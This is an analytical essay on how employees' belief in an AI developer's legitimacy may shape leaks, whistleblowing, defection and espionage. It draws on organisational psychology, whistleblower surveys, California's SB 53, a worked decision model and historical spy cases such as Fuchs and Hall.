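# How the perceived legitimacy of AI developers shapes employee leaks, whistleblowing and defection

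## What do legitimacy, leaking, whistleblowing and defection mean here?

AI developers are the companies that design and train large artificial intelligence models. Their employees have information that outsiders want. Competitors and foreign governments want the technology itself, while regulators and journalists want to know how dangerous it is and whether the company keeps its promises about safety. Contracts and trade-secret law require employees to keep much of this secret. Some talk anyway, and others take what they know to a new employer.

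Social scientists who study governments, courts and companies have long argued that people follow rules more willingly when they believe the rule-maker has a right to make them. If that holds inside AI companies, employees' opinion of their company affects how well it keeps secrets and whether outsiders learn of its misconduct. Perceived legitimacy here means employees' belief that a developer's aims, leaders and procedures are proper and entitle it to their cooperation, whether or not that belief is justified.

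### Legitimacy as a belief

Most management research on legitimacy starts from the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, leaves out "desirable" because the word invites confusion with status and reputation. The omission makes sense for AI, because a developer can be the most prestigious employer in its field while some of its staff think it has no right to do what it does.

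That definition covers how an audience judges but not how it then behaves. The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied the link between the two. For Levi, Tyler and Saks (2012), the central belief is that rules deserve obedience because of who made them or how they were made. People who believe this comply out of obligation, without needing threats or rewards. In their evidence from a range of African societies, citizens' willingness to defer to police, courts and tax departments was associated with trustworthy government and with procedural justice. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions, as distinct from whether one likes the outcome. Unlike employees, citizens cannot resign, so applying the finding to companies is only a reasonable guess until data on employees support it.

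Job satisfaction is easy to mistake for legitimacy because it overlaps with one of the three types Suchman distinguished. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on people taking an organisation so much for granted that they never question it. An engineer with a large stock grant has pragmatic reasons to support her employer, which are hard to separate from job satisfaction, but a rival can win her support by offering more. Moral approval is harder to buy, and even an overworked, miserable researcher may strongly approve of her employer.

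Trust in a manager is narrower than legitimacy. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, defines trust as being willing to be vulnerable to someone because one expects good intentions or behaviour from them. An engineer can trust her team leader in this way and still doubt that the chief executive should decide when to release a dangerous model.

A good record does not guarantee that employees will see a developer as legitimate. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) argues that for states, being largely trustworthy by objective standards is far from enough, because people also want an acceptable justification for who rules and for what policies. Conversely, a persuasive founder may inspire more devotion than the company's conduct warrants, and employees who believe in such a company could stay silent when they ought to speak.

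### What employees pass judgement on

An employee may approve of one part of a developer and reject another. Deephouse and colleagues list founders, top management teams, governance mechanisms and practices among the things whose legitimacy people assess. For an AI company, the main ones are its mission, its leaders, its procedures, and the more basic question of whether a private company should build this technology at all.

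Deephouse and colleagues take from Hirsch and Andrews an older distinction between performance challenges and value challenges. Critics making a performance challenge accuse an organisation of failing at its accepted purpose, while those making a value challenge dispute the purpose itself, and with it the organisation's right to exist. If a developer promises its safety team computing power and does not deliver, staff who complain are making a performance challenge, which management can answer by providing it. A colleague who thinks that no firm answerable to investors should be training such models is making a value challenge, and a fairer internal process will not do much to satisfy him.

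Deephouse and colleagues also distinguish organisations that people accept without question from those that people have examined and found proper. In their example, customers take an established food company for granted, but state inspectors keep checking it, and the inspectors' approval is less secure because it has to be renewed. Employees of AI developers probably resemble the inspectors, because the public argument about whether the technology is safe regularly gives them reason to reconsider.

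### What a developer has to protect

The most valuable secret is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The next most valuable are training methods, which would let a competitor build something similar, and unreleased results, such as an upcoming model's performance. Companies guard these secrets partly through compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee access only to the information their work requires. This also reduces the number of people in a position to notice wrongdoing.

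Evidence of misconduct is different from a trade secret, though the same files may contain both. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade secret as confidential information that gives a business a competitive edge. Training techniques clearly qualify, but a finding that a model poses a substantial risk may not, since it gives competitors little technical advantage. A regulator can often act on such a finding without seeing the model's weights. In practice, the two can be hard to separate, because a convincing report of a dangerous result may have to explain how the testers got it, and that explanation can include a trade secret.

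### The acts

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines whistleblowing as "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to do something about them. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, and they may stay anonymous. Some, such as auditors, report wrongdoing as part of their job. The definition covers both internal reports (to managers, a hotline or the board) and external ones (to a regulator, legislator, outside expert or journalist), although other scholars of the time used the word only for people who reported externally.

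Their definition already contains the word "illegitimate", so "people report what they consider illegitimate" is close to true by definition. They argue that whistleblowing may occur when some members of an organisation think an activity lies outside the organisation's authority, while suggesting an improvement to a practice that everyone accepts is some other form of dissent. The claim worth testing is about the employee's view of the developer as a whole. Somebody who thinks the company is legitimate may still find one of its practices intolerable and report it for the company's sake.

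A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential information, usually anonymous and usually to the press. The information need not concern wrongdoing and could be, for example, a product launch date. Leaking and whistleblowing can overlap. A tester who anonymously sends a newspaper proof that her employer hid a danger has leaked, and she has also blown the whistle by Near and Miceli's definition.

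Open dissent means criticising the company under one's own name, without necessarily revealing anything secret. Wilson and colleagues recount that in 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter titled *A Right to Warn*. Seven of them dissented openly by giving their names, and the other six signed anonymously. Some employers try to prevent open dissent with a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. Resignation ends the employment and may be silent. It becomes defection when the person goes on to serve a rival company, an opposing campaign or another state. These destinations have little in common. Taking a job at a competitor is ordinary and mostly lawful, while working for a foreign government may not be.

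Security agencies have standard definitions for the remaining acts. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes espionage as covert or illicit spying to obtain confidential information for military, political, strategic or financial advantage. It defines sabotage as deliberate harm to an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure, and theft as stealing money or ideas. The boundaries between these acts are not fixed. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the American intelligence and security association INSA, includes traditional espionage under theft.

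The table compares the acts. Its legal column describes the general position in the United States, where protection depends heavily on the state and on what the person reports.

| Act | What the person discloses | To whom | May the law protect it? | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Evidence of wrongdoing or danger | Managers, a hotline, the board | Often | Those responsible; the reporter, if managers retaliate |
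| External report to government | The same evidence, with trade secrets if necessary | A regulator or other authority | Often, if the report concerns a breach of law | The company; the reporter |
| External report to the press or an outside expert | The same evidence | Someone who can publicise or assess it | Seldom | The company; the reporter; the public, if details are dangerous |
| Leak | Any confidential information | Usually the press, anonymously | Seldom | The company; colleagues who fall under suspicion |
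| Open dissent | Opinions, often nothing secret | Colleagues or the public | Sometimes; contracts may restrict it | The company's reputation; the dissenter's career |
| Resignation | Nothing, or a reason for leaving | Nobody in particular | Yes, people may quit | The company, which loses skills |
| Defection to a rival company | Skill and experience | A competitor | Usually the move, but not taking secrets | The former employer |
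| Defection to an opposing campaign | Judgement and inside experience | Campaigners, and through them the public | Usually the move, but duties of confidence continue | The former employer's standing |
| Defection to another state | Expertise, perhaps secrets | A foreign government or its companies | Depends on secrecy and export rules | The employer; the home country |
| Espionage | Secrets, covertly | Usually a foreign government | No | The employer; the country |
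| Theft | Weights, code or documents | A buyer, a rival, or nobody yet | No | The employer; the public, if the model is dangerous |
| Sabotage | Nothing | Nobody | No | The employer; its users |

Security specialists group many of these acts under "insider threat", the risk that someone with authorised access will harm the organisation by theft, disclosure or sabotage. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust through potentially harmful behaviour, and they list leaking alongside espionage and fraud. Near and Miceli argue against classing whistleblowing as employee deviance, because deviant acts such as embezzlement aim to damage the organisation. An employee who takes proof of a cover-up to a newspaper may therefore count as an insider threat in security research and as a whistleblower in management research. Anyone counting "insider incidents" has to decide first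 which field's terms to use.

The two literatures also treat motive differently. CISA describes intentional threats as acts for personal benefit or out of personal grievance, such as wanting to "get even" over a missed promotion. That description leaves out conviction, though some people break the rules because they think their employer is doing something wrong. An ideologically motivated insider is someone with authorised access who breaks the rules mainly out of moral or political conviction, rather than for money, status or revenge. People can have mixed motives, and they tend to describe their own in the best light.

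### Exit, voice and loyalty

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman offered a simple way to connect these acts. When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes leaving harder, so it makes people more likely to complain.

Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up essay to his book of the same title, argued that he had underrated voice, or speaking up. Voice usually takes time and effort, but some people experience it as a benefit when the public interest is at stake. Customers switch brands if a company's food starts to taste worse, but they protest if it becomes a health hazard. By the same reasoning, an employee of an AI developer who dislikes the product plans will look for another job, while one who fears that the product could help somebody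 build a weapon is more likely to speak up. Hirschman was writing mainly about customers and shareholders, who do not depend on the firm for a salary, so employees may well have more to lose by speaking up than he allowed.

Internal reporting, external reporting and open dissent are forms of voice, and so are many leaks, though the leaker is anonymous. Resignation and defection to a rival are forms of exit, and someone who joins an opposing campaign exits first and then uses voice. Theft, espionage and sabotage fit the exit and voice scheme badly, because it describes ways to get a failing organisation to recover, and a thief doesn't need it to.

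Perceived legitimacy is one possible reason for employees to be loyal. By Hirschman's reasoning, it should make them less likely to leave but more likely to complain internally. A developer whose staff believe in it may therefore receive more internal reports than one whose staff have given up.

### One memo, four recipients

In an invented case, a safety tester at a large AI developer in California holds an internal memo about an unreleased model. In tests, the model gave expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company's published safety framework rules out releasing such a model, but the release is two weeks away. The memo's appendix describes the test method and parts of the training process.

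She can take the memo to the board. This is internal reporting, and Near and Miceli would count it as whistleblowing because she is going over her supervisor's head. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the board must receive updates on disclosures every quarter. Because she has only two weeks left, she might prefer to write to the directors herself.

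If she goes to the state's Attorney General, she is reporting externally. Any employee may report a suspected breach of SB 53, and failure to follow a published framework is one. Without a breach, her protection would depend on her job. In that case, according to the Institute for Law & AI, only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The protection very likely covers a safety tester but not a colleague in billing who came across the same memo.

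Sending it anonymously to a reporter is a leak, and also external whistleblowing, because publicity might stop the release. Her legal protection is much weaker here. SB 53 does not list journalists among its protected recipients, and Wilson and colleagues note that the whistleblower exemption in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosure to officials and attorneys but not to the media. It also matters whether she sends the test result, which informs the public, or the appendix, which mostly informs competitors and perhaps someone who wants a weapon.

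Finally, she can offer the memo to a rival in exchange for a job. The rival cannot stop the release and wants the appendix more than the warning. This is both theft of confidential material and defection to a rival company, and no whistleblower law helps her. If the rival is secretly acting for a foreign government, it is espionage.

Even if she acts from conviction in every case, only some of these choices make her an ideologically motivated insider, because going to the board or the Attorney General through a lawful channel breaks no valid rule, while going to the reporter probably does. A fall in leaks is hard to interpret without knowing whether employees were content, were frightened, or had found someone inside who would listen to their concerns. The hypothesis under test is therefore only that developers whose employees see them as legitimate face fewer ideologically motivated insiders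 than other developers.

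## Why would doubts about an employer lead people to leak, report or leave?

Leakers are hard to survey because they have good reason to stay hidden. Psychologists know more about why employees follow rules, report wrongdoing and want to stay in a job, mostly from studies of banks, government departments and online volunteers. Little of this research covers AI companies, but it gives reason to expect that an employee who stops believing in her employer will feel less bound by its rules, worry less about being disloyal, and no longer expect managers to act on a complaint.

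### Obeying when nobody is watching

Tom Tyler and Steven Blader compared legitimacy with fear of punishment as reasons for following workplace rules in two surveys published in 2005. According to their article for NYU Stern, the business school where Blader taught, the first survey covered one division of a multinational bank. The 540 employees who replied had worked there for 13 years on average and earned about $84,000 a year. Tyler and Blader asked how often they followed their supervisor's policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they ignored work rules.

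Some of the other questions measured whether employees thought those in charge deserved obedience and whether they shared the company's values. The rest measured how closely supervisors watched them and how much it would hurt them to be caught breaking rules. Among the bankers, legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than the threat of punishment did.

The second survey covered many industries, with 4,430 employees across the United States and 831 supervisors who could check the employees' accounts of themselves, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*, a summary of the research. The results were mostly similar, but this time employees who expected to get caught did follow rules more. Detection and punishment mattered more than legitimacy and shared values for everyday compliance, but less for obeying rules unobserved and for not breaking them.

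Keeping secrets depends mostly on employees following the rules when nobody is watching. A researcher who remembers an unreleased result can describe it to a journalist over dinner, and no computer log will show it. *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) cites an estimate that incentives at work account for only about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour. Not all of the other 90% is due to legitimacy, since it also includes personality, habit and other unmeasured factors.

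The surveys' measure of legitimacy overlaps with the obedience it is meant to explain. One of the statements was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and people who agree with that will naturally tend to obey their supervisors. Using supervisors' ratings helps correct for employees who flatter themselves, but not for this overlap. The surveys also covered ordinary rules, so they don't show whether the same beliefs would keep someone quiet about a dangerous product. Tyler explicitly sets aside companies whose leaders create an unethical climate so that they can break rules for profit, although whistleblowing would do the most good there.

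Tyler also argues that the belief in legitimacy comes mainly from procedural justice. Employees who think management makes decisions fairly are more likely to see its rules as legitimate and its values as close to their own. If he is right, a developer that overrules its safety staff after hearing them out should lose less of their support than one that ignores them. He adds that employees who feel short-changed by a company may not regard stealing from it as immoral. Someone who thinks the company broke its promises first could justify a leak to herself in the same way.

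### Fairness against loyalty

People who feel less bound by the rules still need a reason to break them, and many whistleblowers act because they think somebody is suffering an injustice. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes the decision to report as a conflict between fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which means favouring one's own group. It reports five studies run on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

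In one study, 83 people rated how likely they were to report seven offences, ranging from the theft of a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, though the correlation was a modest 0.28. To test whether these values affected willingness to report, the researchers asked 142 other people to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Willingness to report then averaged 4.98 on a seven-point scale among those who had praised justice and 4.47 among those who had praised loyalty. In a repeat with 151 people, who believed the essay belonged to a separate study, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30.

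The essays had the largest effect when the imagined offender was a relative or friend, and almost no effect when the offender was a stranger. This matters for small, close-knit research teams, where an engineer who has lost all faith in the chief executive may still hesitate to expose a close colleague's mistake.

Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they could have reported someone. Independent readers found that 44 of the 61 who had reported gave fairness as a reason, compared with 4 of the 74 who had not. Loyalty appeared in the accounts of 14 who had reported and 36 who had not. In the last study, 157 people saw a sloppy piece of typing, supposedly by the previous participant, and could recommend excluding that person from future work. Those who had just written about fairness were again harsher, at 4.36 against 3.72. This is closer to real reporting than an imagined case,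 but participants risked nothing by reporting an anonymous stranger.

Waytz and colleagues suggest that people might think of whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society as a whole. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between several loyalties, not only between loyalty and fairness. In their view, reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may make it easier for them to speak up. A developer that tells its staff they are working for the good of humanity is giving them such a reminder. Employees who believe in the company can be loyal to both it and humanity, but if they begin to doubt it, they may have to choose between the two.

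### What federal employees did

In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) used a 2010 survey of US federal employees to test whether these values matter at work, where reporting has consequences. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which guards fair treatment in the civil service, invited 71,970 people to take part and received 42,020 replies. Of those who replied, 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. The researchers compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had not reported it.

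Concern for other people and society was the strongest of fourteen predictors of reporting wrongdoing. With each extra point on that scale, the odds of having reported were 1.32 times as high. With each extra point of worry about disloyalty, such as damaging the agency's reputation or relations with co-workers, the odds were 12% lower. Overall, 57% of the employees in the comparison had reported. From that average, one more point of concern for others corresponds to a reporting rate of roughly 64%, and one more point of worry about disloyalty to about 54%. The disloyalty result became borderline once the researchers allowed for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was.

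The survey's measure of organisational fairness comes closest to perceived legitimacy. It covered whether the agency treated employees fairly, filled jobs through open competition and prevented discrimination, so it measures procedural justice more than belief in the agency's mission. Employees who rated their agency as fairer were more likely to report wrongdoing, and those who did report were more likely to keep their reports internal. The effects are small, as one more point on the five-point scale was associated with a rise from 57% to about 60% in the share who reported, and from 80% to about 82% in the share of reporters who kept their reports internal. Job satisfaction and satisfaction with managers had no clear relation to either choice.

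Most of the employees who reported wrongdoing to an external body (272 of 359) had also reported it internally. The other 87, just 5% of the 1,764, reported it only externally. The survey counts watchdog agencies, the police, unions, Congress and the news media as external, so it is unclear from the figures how many people leaked to the press. Most of the wrongdoing was wasted money, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety, the kind of problem that most worries staff at AI companies.

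These employees described their values after they had reported or kept quiet, and some may have adjusted their descriptions to fit what they had done. Dungan and colleagues therefore asked 150 online workers about their values and workplaces before asking whether they would report a colleague or boss. Concern for others and worry about disloyalty were again the strongest predictors, and the only statistically significant ones. This order avoids the earlier problem, but the workers were responding to an imagined event.

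*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. It found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people intended to report than to whether they did. In the federal survey, for example, employees who feared reprisals were less willing to report in hypothetical cases, but fear of reprisals had no relation to what employees had done about real ones. Dungan and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which only 9.4% of people blew the whistle when they had the chance.

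Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, points out that after 2005 researchers kept repeating the worry that intentions may not lead to action, but did little more to test it. The essay experiments therefore probably overstate how much a change in attitude would affect behaviour in a real company. Any poll that asks an AI developer's staff whether they would speak up probably has the same problem.

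### Believers who feel betrayed

Commitment usually helps an institution because committed people tend to see the same treatment as fairer, and one bad experience seldom destroys their loyalty. But Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider (1992), in *The Influence of Prior Commitment to an Institution*, found that committed people can also react worst when they feel unfairly treated. A developer therefore can't rely simply on recruiting people who believe in it.

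Their first study followed employees who had kept their jobs through a round of layoffs. It examined how changes in their attitudes and behaviour at work depended on how committed they had been beforehand and how fairly they thought the layoffs had been decided. The second looked at citizens' commitment to legal authorities after a recent encounter with them. In both, people who had been highly committed and felt that the institution had treated them unfairly reacted most negatively. This may partly be because someone who starts with a high opinion has further to fall, so a steep drop does not prove that a disappointed believer ends up more hostile than a colleague who never cared. Neither study looked at leaks or whistleblowing.

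Even so, this is the most important complication for the idea that legitimacy protects secrets. AI developers that present themselves as unusually responsible attract people who care about responsibility. An engineer who came for the salary may not mind if the company drops a safety promise, but a colleague who took the job because of that promise may feel deceived. A developer with a strong mission could therefore have few leaks for years, then several at once after a decision its staff see as a betrayal. Both studies concerned perceived unfairness, so how a company makes such a decision may matter as much as the decision itself.

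Disappointed believers can also leave. Edwards and Cable (2009) surveyed employees of four organisations to learn why people who share their employer's values are more satisfied and more inclined to stay. Trust in the organisation and its members explained more than the other factors they compared, which included better communication and liking one's colleagues. An employee who decides that her company does not share her values after all is likely to trust it less and so think about leaving. But this is again evidence about intentions, and it does not show whether people who leave over values go to a rival company, to an opposing campaign or out of the industry.

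### The motives of known whistleblowers

Studies of people who did speak out don't have to rely on stated intentions, but they provide little information about those who stayed silent. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They used interviews and press reports to work out each person's motives, and left the motive undetermined when the evidence was thin.

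At least 26 of the 30 (87%) had a moral motive. At least 10 had a grudge, and 8 had some financial motive. The categories overlap, and the totals imply that at least 6 people had both a moral motive and a grudge. Whistleblowers have an interest in sounding principled, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case, but nobody can fully check another person's motives. The 87% includes people for whom a moral motive was only one of several, so it may overstate the share of ideologically motivated insiders, who act mainly from conviction.

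Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported internally and half externally, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. In 12 of the 17 cases with enough evidence on this point, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act. Only 2 of the 30 had hesitated because of the damage to their organisation. That seems to contradict the research on loyalty, but the most loyal employees probably never spoke up, so they would not appear on a list of whistleblowers.

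At least two-thirds of the organisations in the sample had faced whistleblowers before. This is weak evidence that bad employers produce whistleblowers, because the typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees, enough for several to come forward at almost any employer. The sample also leans towards famous cases that ended in a successful disclosure. Only 4 of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, so the sample is a poor guide to leakers.

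*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) draws on interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers identified in 17 federal fraud cases. Of the 22 who had worked for the company they reported, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally. Managers told 12 of the 22 to drop the matter and do as they were told, and assured another 4 that the practice was legal.

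The share who began internally is 50% in the 30 cases and 82% among the drug-company insiders, while 95% of the federal employees who reported did so internally at some point. The samples probably explain much of the difference. The federal survey caught many routine complaints that a supervisor could deal with, whereas people who only tell a supervisor don't become famous whistleblowers. Of the three figures, the survey's 95% is the best guide to ordinary behaviour.

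The law used in these drug-industry cases gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. The median payment was $3 million, yet all 26 told the interviewers that money had not motivated them. Eleven cited integrity, seven justice, seven protecting the public, and five protecting themselves from blame. The denials about money are hard to believe entirely, but only six had set out to bring such a lawsuit. Most of the others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had followed the advice of family or friends.

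Sixteen of the 22 insiders noticed the fraud after changing jobs, ten when they joined a new company and six when they were promoted. Many of those who talked about justice were new employees who felt like outsiders. Newcomers have had less time to form loyalties or get used to how things are done. Fast-growing AI developers have many newcomers, so some of their staff will always see the company's habits as an outsider would.

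### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation can show how these influences combine. All the numbers are assumed, and real people do not decide this way. The value of each route is the chance that it works, multiplied by the harm the employee thinks is at stake, minus the personal cost and the cost of feeling disloyal:

Value = chance it works × perceived harm − personal cost − loyalty cost

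Suppose the safety tester with the memo rates the harm at 100 and staying silent at zero. While she trusts the company, she gives an internal report a 40% chance of working, with a personal penalty of 5 and no loyalty penalty. An external report has a 30% chance, a personal penalty of 20 and a loyalty penalty of 15. When trust collapses, she gives an internal report only a 5% chance, and its personal penalty rises to 10 because she expects managers to punish her. The loyalty penalty for an external report falls to 2. The table also includes the case in which only her view of internal reporting changes and the case in which only the loyalty penalty falls.

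| Situation | Internal report | External report | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts the company | 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 | 0.3 × 100 − 20 − 15 = −5 | Internal report |
| She still feels loyal but expects managers to ignore her | 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 | 0.3 × 100 − 20 − 15 = −5 | Silence |
| She no longer feels loyal but expects managers to act | 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 | 0.3 × 100 − 20 − 2 = 8 | Internal report |
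| Trust collapses entirely | 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 | 0.3 × 100 − 20 − 2 = 8 | External report |

Here, legitimacy raises internal reports and lowers external ones. The differences in the federal survey ran in the same direction but were much smaller. With these numbers, losing her loyalty would not by itself lead the tester to report externally. As long as the personal harm from an internal report stays at 5, she prefers to report internally whenever she thinks it has more than a 13% chance of working. Often she will learn the true chance only by trying, as the drug-company insiders did when their managers brushed them off.

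Anonymity can change the best choice in the second row. If she thinks nobody will trace the leak, she might rate the personal consequences of going outside at 10 instead of 20. The leak is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 − 15 = 5, which is better than silence unless anonymity also makes her much less convincing. When trust is intact, the leak is still worth only 5, against 35 for an internal report. A graver danger has a similar effect in the second row, where even an open external report becomes better than silence once she rates the harm above about 117.

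An external report is worth more to the betrayed believer than the last row shows. If she thinks exposing the company is the loyal thing to do, because it has abandoned the mission they shared, her loyalty cost becomes a benefit. Changing it from 2 to −5 raises the value of the report to 15. She may also rate the harm higher than a less idealistic colleague would, which would raise the value further.

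Trust can also affect the estimate of harm. An employee who admires her company may assume that its leaders have already considered the danger in the memo, and rate the harm at 10 instead of 100. An internal report is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1, so she says nothing, even though she is confident that managers would listen.

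## Did spies betray governments they no longer believed in?

Spies are easier to study than leakers, because courts try them, archives release their files decades later, and many of them want to explain themselves. Some did turn against a government after losing faith in it, most clearly the Soviet officials who worked for Britain or the United States. But among known American spies, money has been a more common motive than conviction, and several of the most famous ideological spies had never believed in the governments they betrayed.

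### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Intelligence officers sort motives for spying with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traced the acronym to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a Soviet KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Doubts about a government's right to rule count as ideology. Anger at an unfair superior usually counts as ego, but it is also a complaint about procedural justice, so perceived legitimacy falls under both ideology and ego.

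Real people often fit none of the four motives well. Harry Gold carried secrets from Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, to Soviet officers. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* that Gold took little money, was not coerced, and was only mildly sympathetic to the Soviet Union. Mostly he wanted friends and approval. After his arrest he wanted the FBI agents to like him too, so he told them everything. Payment can also mislead observers about an agent's motive. Petkus notes that some agents take money but act mainly out of anger at a system that battered their egos.

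Spies' own explanations are weak evidence because acting on principle sounds better than acting to pay off debts, especially in court. Oleg Kalugin, a KGB general who later settled in the United States, traced his rebellion against communism to events such as the fall of Khrushchev in 1964 and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. *Intrigue, Power and the Family Dog*, a review of his memoir in The Moscow Times, objected that he did nothing until he lost his privileges in 1990.

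Intelligence services also have reasons to flatter the people who come over to them. *The art of agent-running*, an essay from the Western side in Engelsberg Ideas, describes such recruits as betraying "not their countries but their own deeply flawed governments". On the Soviet side, Kalugin was delighted that the British intelligence officer Kim Philby and the US Navy's John Walker "had decided to help our cause" (Washington Times, 2009), although Walker spied for money.

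### The motives of 209 Americans

The best figures come from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The centre's coders judged each person's motives from press reports, books and other open sources. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime to later self-justification, but for some people they had only the latter. The table gives each person's only or main motive, grouped by when the spying began.

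| Only or main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Herbig's category of "divided loyalties" covers spies who put another country or cause ahead of the United States. It groups Communists and supporters of terrorist groups with people who simply wanted to help a country they loved, and Herbig has no separate category for ideology. Ben-Ami Kadish, an army engineer who grew up in British Palestine, lent about 150 classified documents to an Israeli official between 1979 and 1985. He told the court he had thought he was helping Israel "without harming the United States". Nothing in his case suggests he had stopped believing in the American government.

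The 35% is therefore a poor measure of how many recent spies had lost faith in their government. Herbig links the rise partly to easier contact with other countries and to more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. She also counts more kinds of offence in the later period, such as leaks and illegal exports. Traditional espionage for a foreign government fell from 95% of cases in the 1980s to 78% after 1990.

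Herbig defines disgruntlement as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually over treatment at work. It played some part for 59 of the 209 people (28%) but was the sole motive for only 11. Grievances seem to have led to spying mostly in combination with another motive, often money.

Most of the recent spies earned nothing, but not necessarily because they were idealists. Over the whole period, 94 people received no payment, and the authorities caught 46 of them before they could hand anything over. Only 24 acted for a cause or another country and so sought no money.

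Taylor and Snow (2010) studied Cold War cases and found that money was the main motive in about 55% of them. They also found that ideology was becoming less important and disgruntlement more important. These findings fit Herbig's figures on money and loyalty up to 1989, but her figures for disgruntlement as a main motive fell in the 1980s. With so few cases, coding a handful of them differently could reverse such a trend.

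Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, applied the American approach to European court convictions between 2010 and 2021 and found that most of the spies worked outside defence and intelligence agencies. In a later Swedish study of 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe, more than half had received money, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. The motives again matched the four in MICE.

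### Three physicists at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was already a Communist when he fled Nazi Germany for Britain, where he later joined the atomic bomb project. He volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1942. In his 1950 confession, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he recalled that at first he meant only to tell the Soviets that the work was going on. He eventually gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he considered the worst thing he had done. His colleagues at Los Alamos noticed nothing. He told his interrogator that he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying.

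Fuchs began to withhold information after the war, when he returned to Britain and worked at Harwell, the country's atomic research centre. In his confession he described a new respect for the English people he met there, who had a "deep rooted firmness" he could not explain. He last handed over information in early 1949, almost a year before he confessed. If his account is honest, Fuchs, who had never accepted his hosts' authority, gave away less as he came to think better of them. He had reason to please his interrogator, but he was not simply protecting himself, since according to The National Archives his conviction rested solely on his confession.

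Theodore Hall was 19 when he contacted Soviet officials in late 1944. He gave them a description of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core, and supplied more details twice in 1945. Half a century later, Hall wrote that he had worried about "an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war (The Spokesman-Review, *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*). He feared that a fascist government might come to power in the United States and use the bomb to dominate the world.

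The Independent's *Obituary: Theodore Hall* warns that Hall is the only source for how and why he became a spy. Wellerstein suspects that the argument about the balance of power came later and that a clever teenager's ego had a lot to do with his spying. Hall admitted that he had been "far too sure" of himself and wrong about the Soviet state, but he still thought he had been essentially right. If his account is true, he objected to any country having a monopoly on the bomb, so the laboratory could not have won him over by treating him better.

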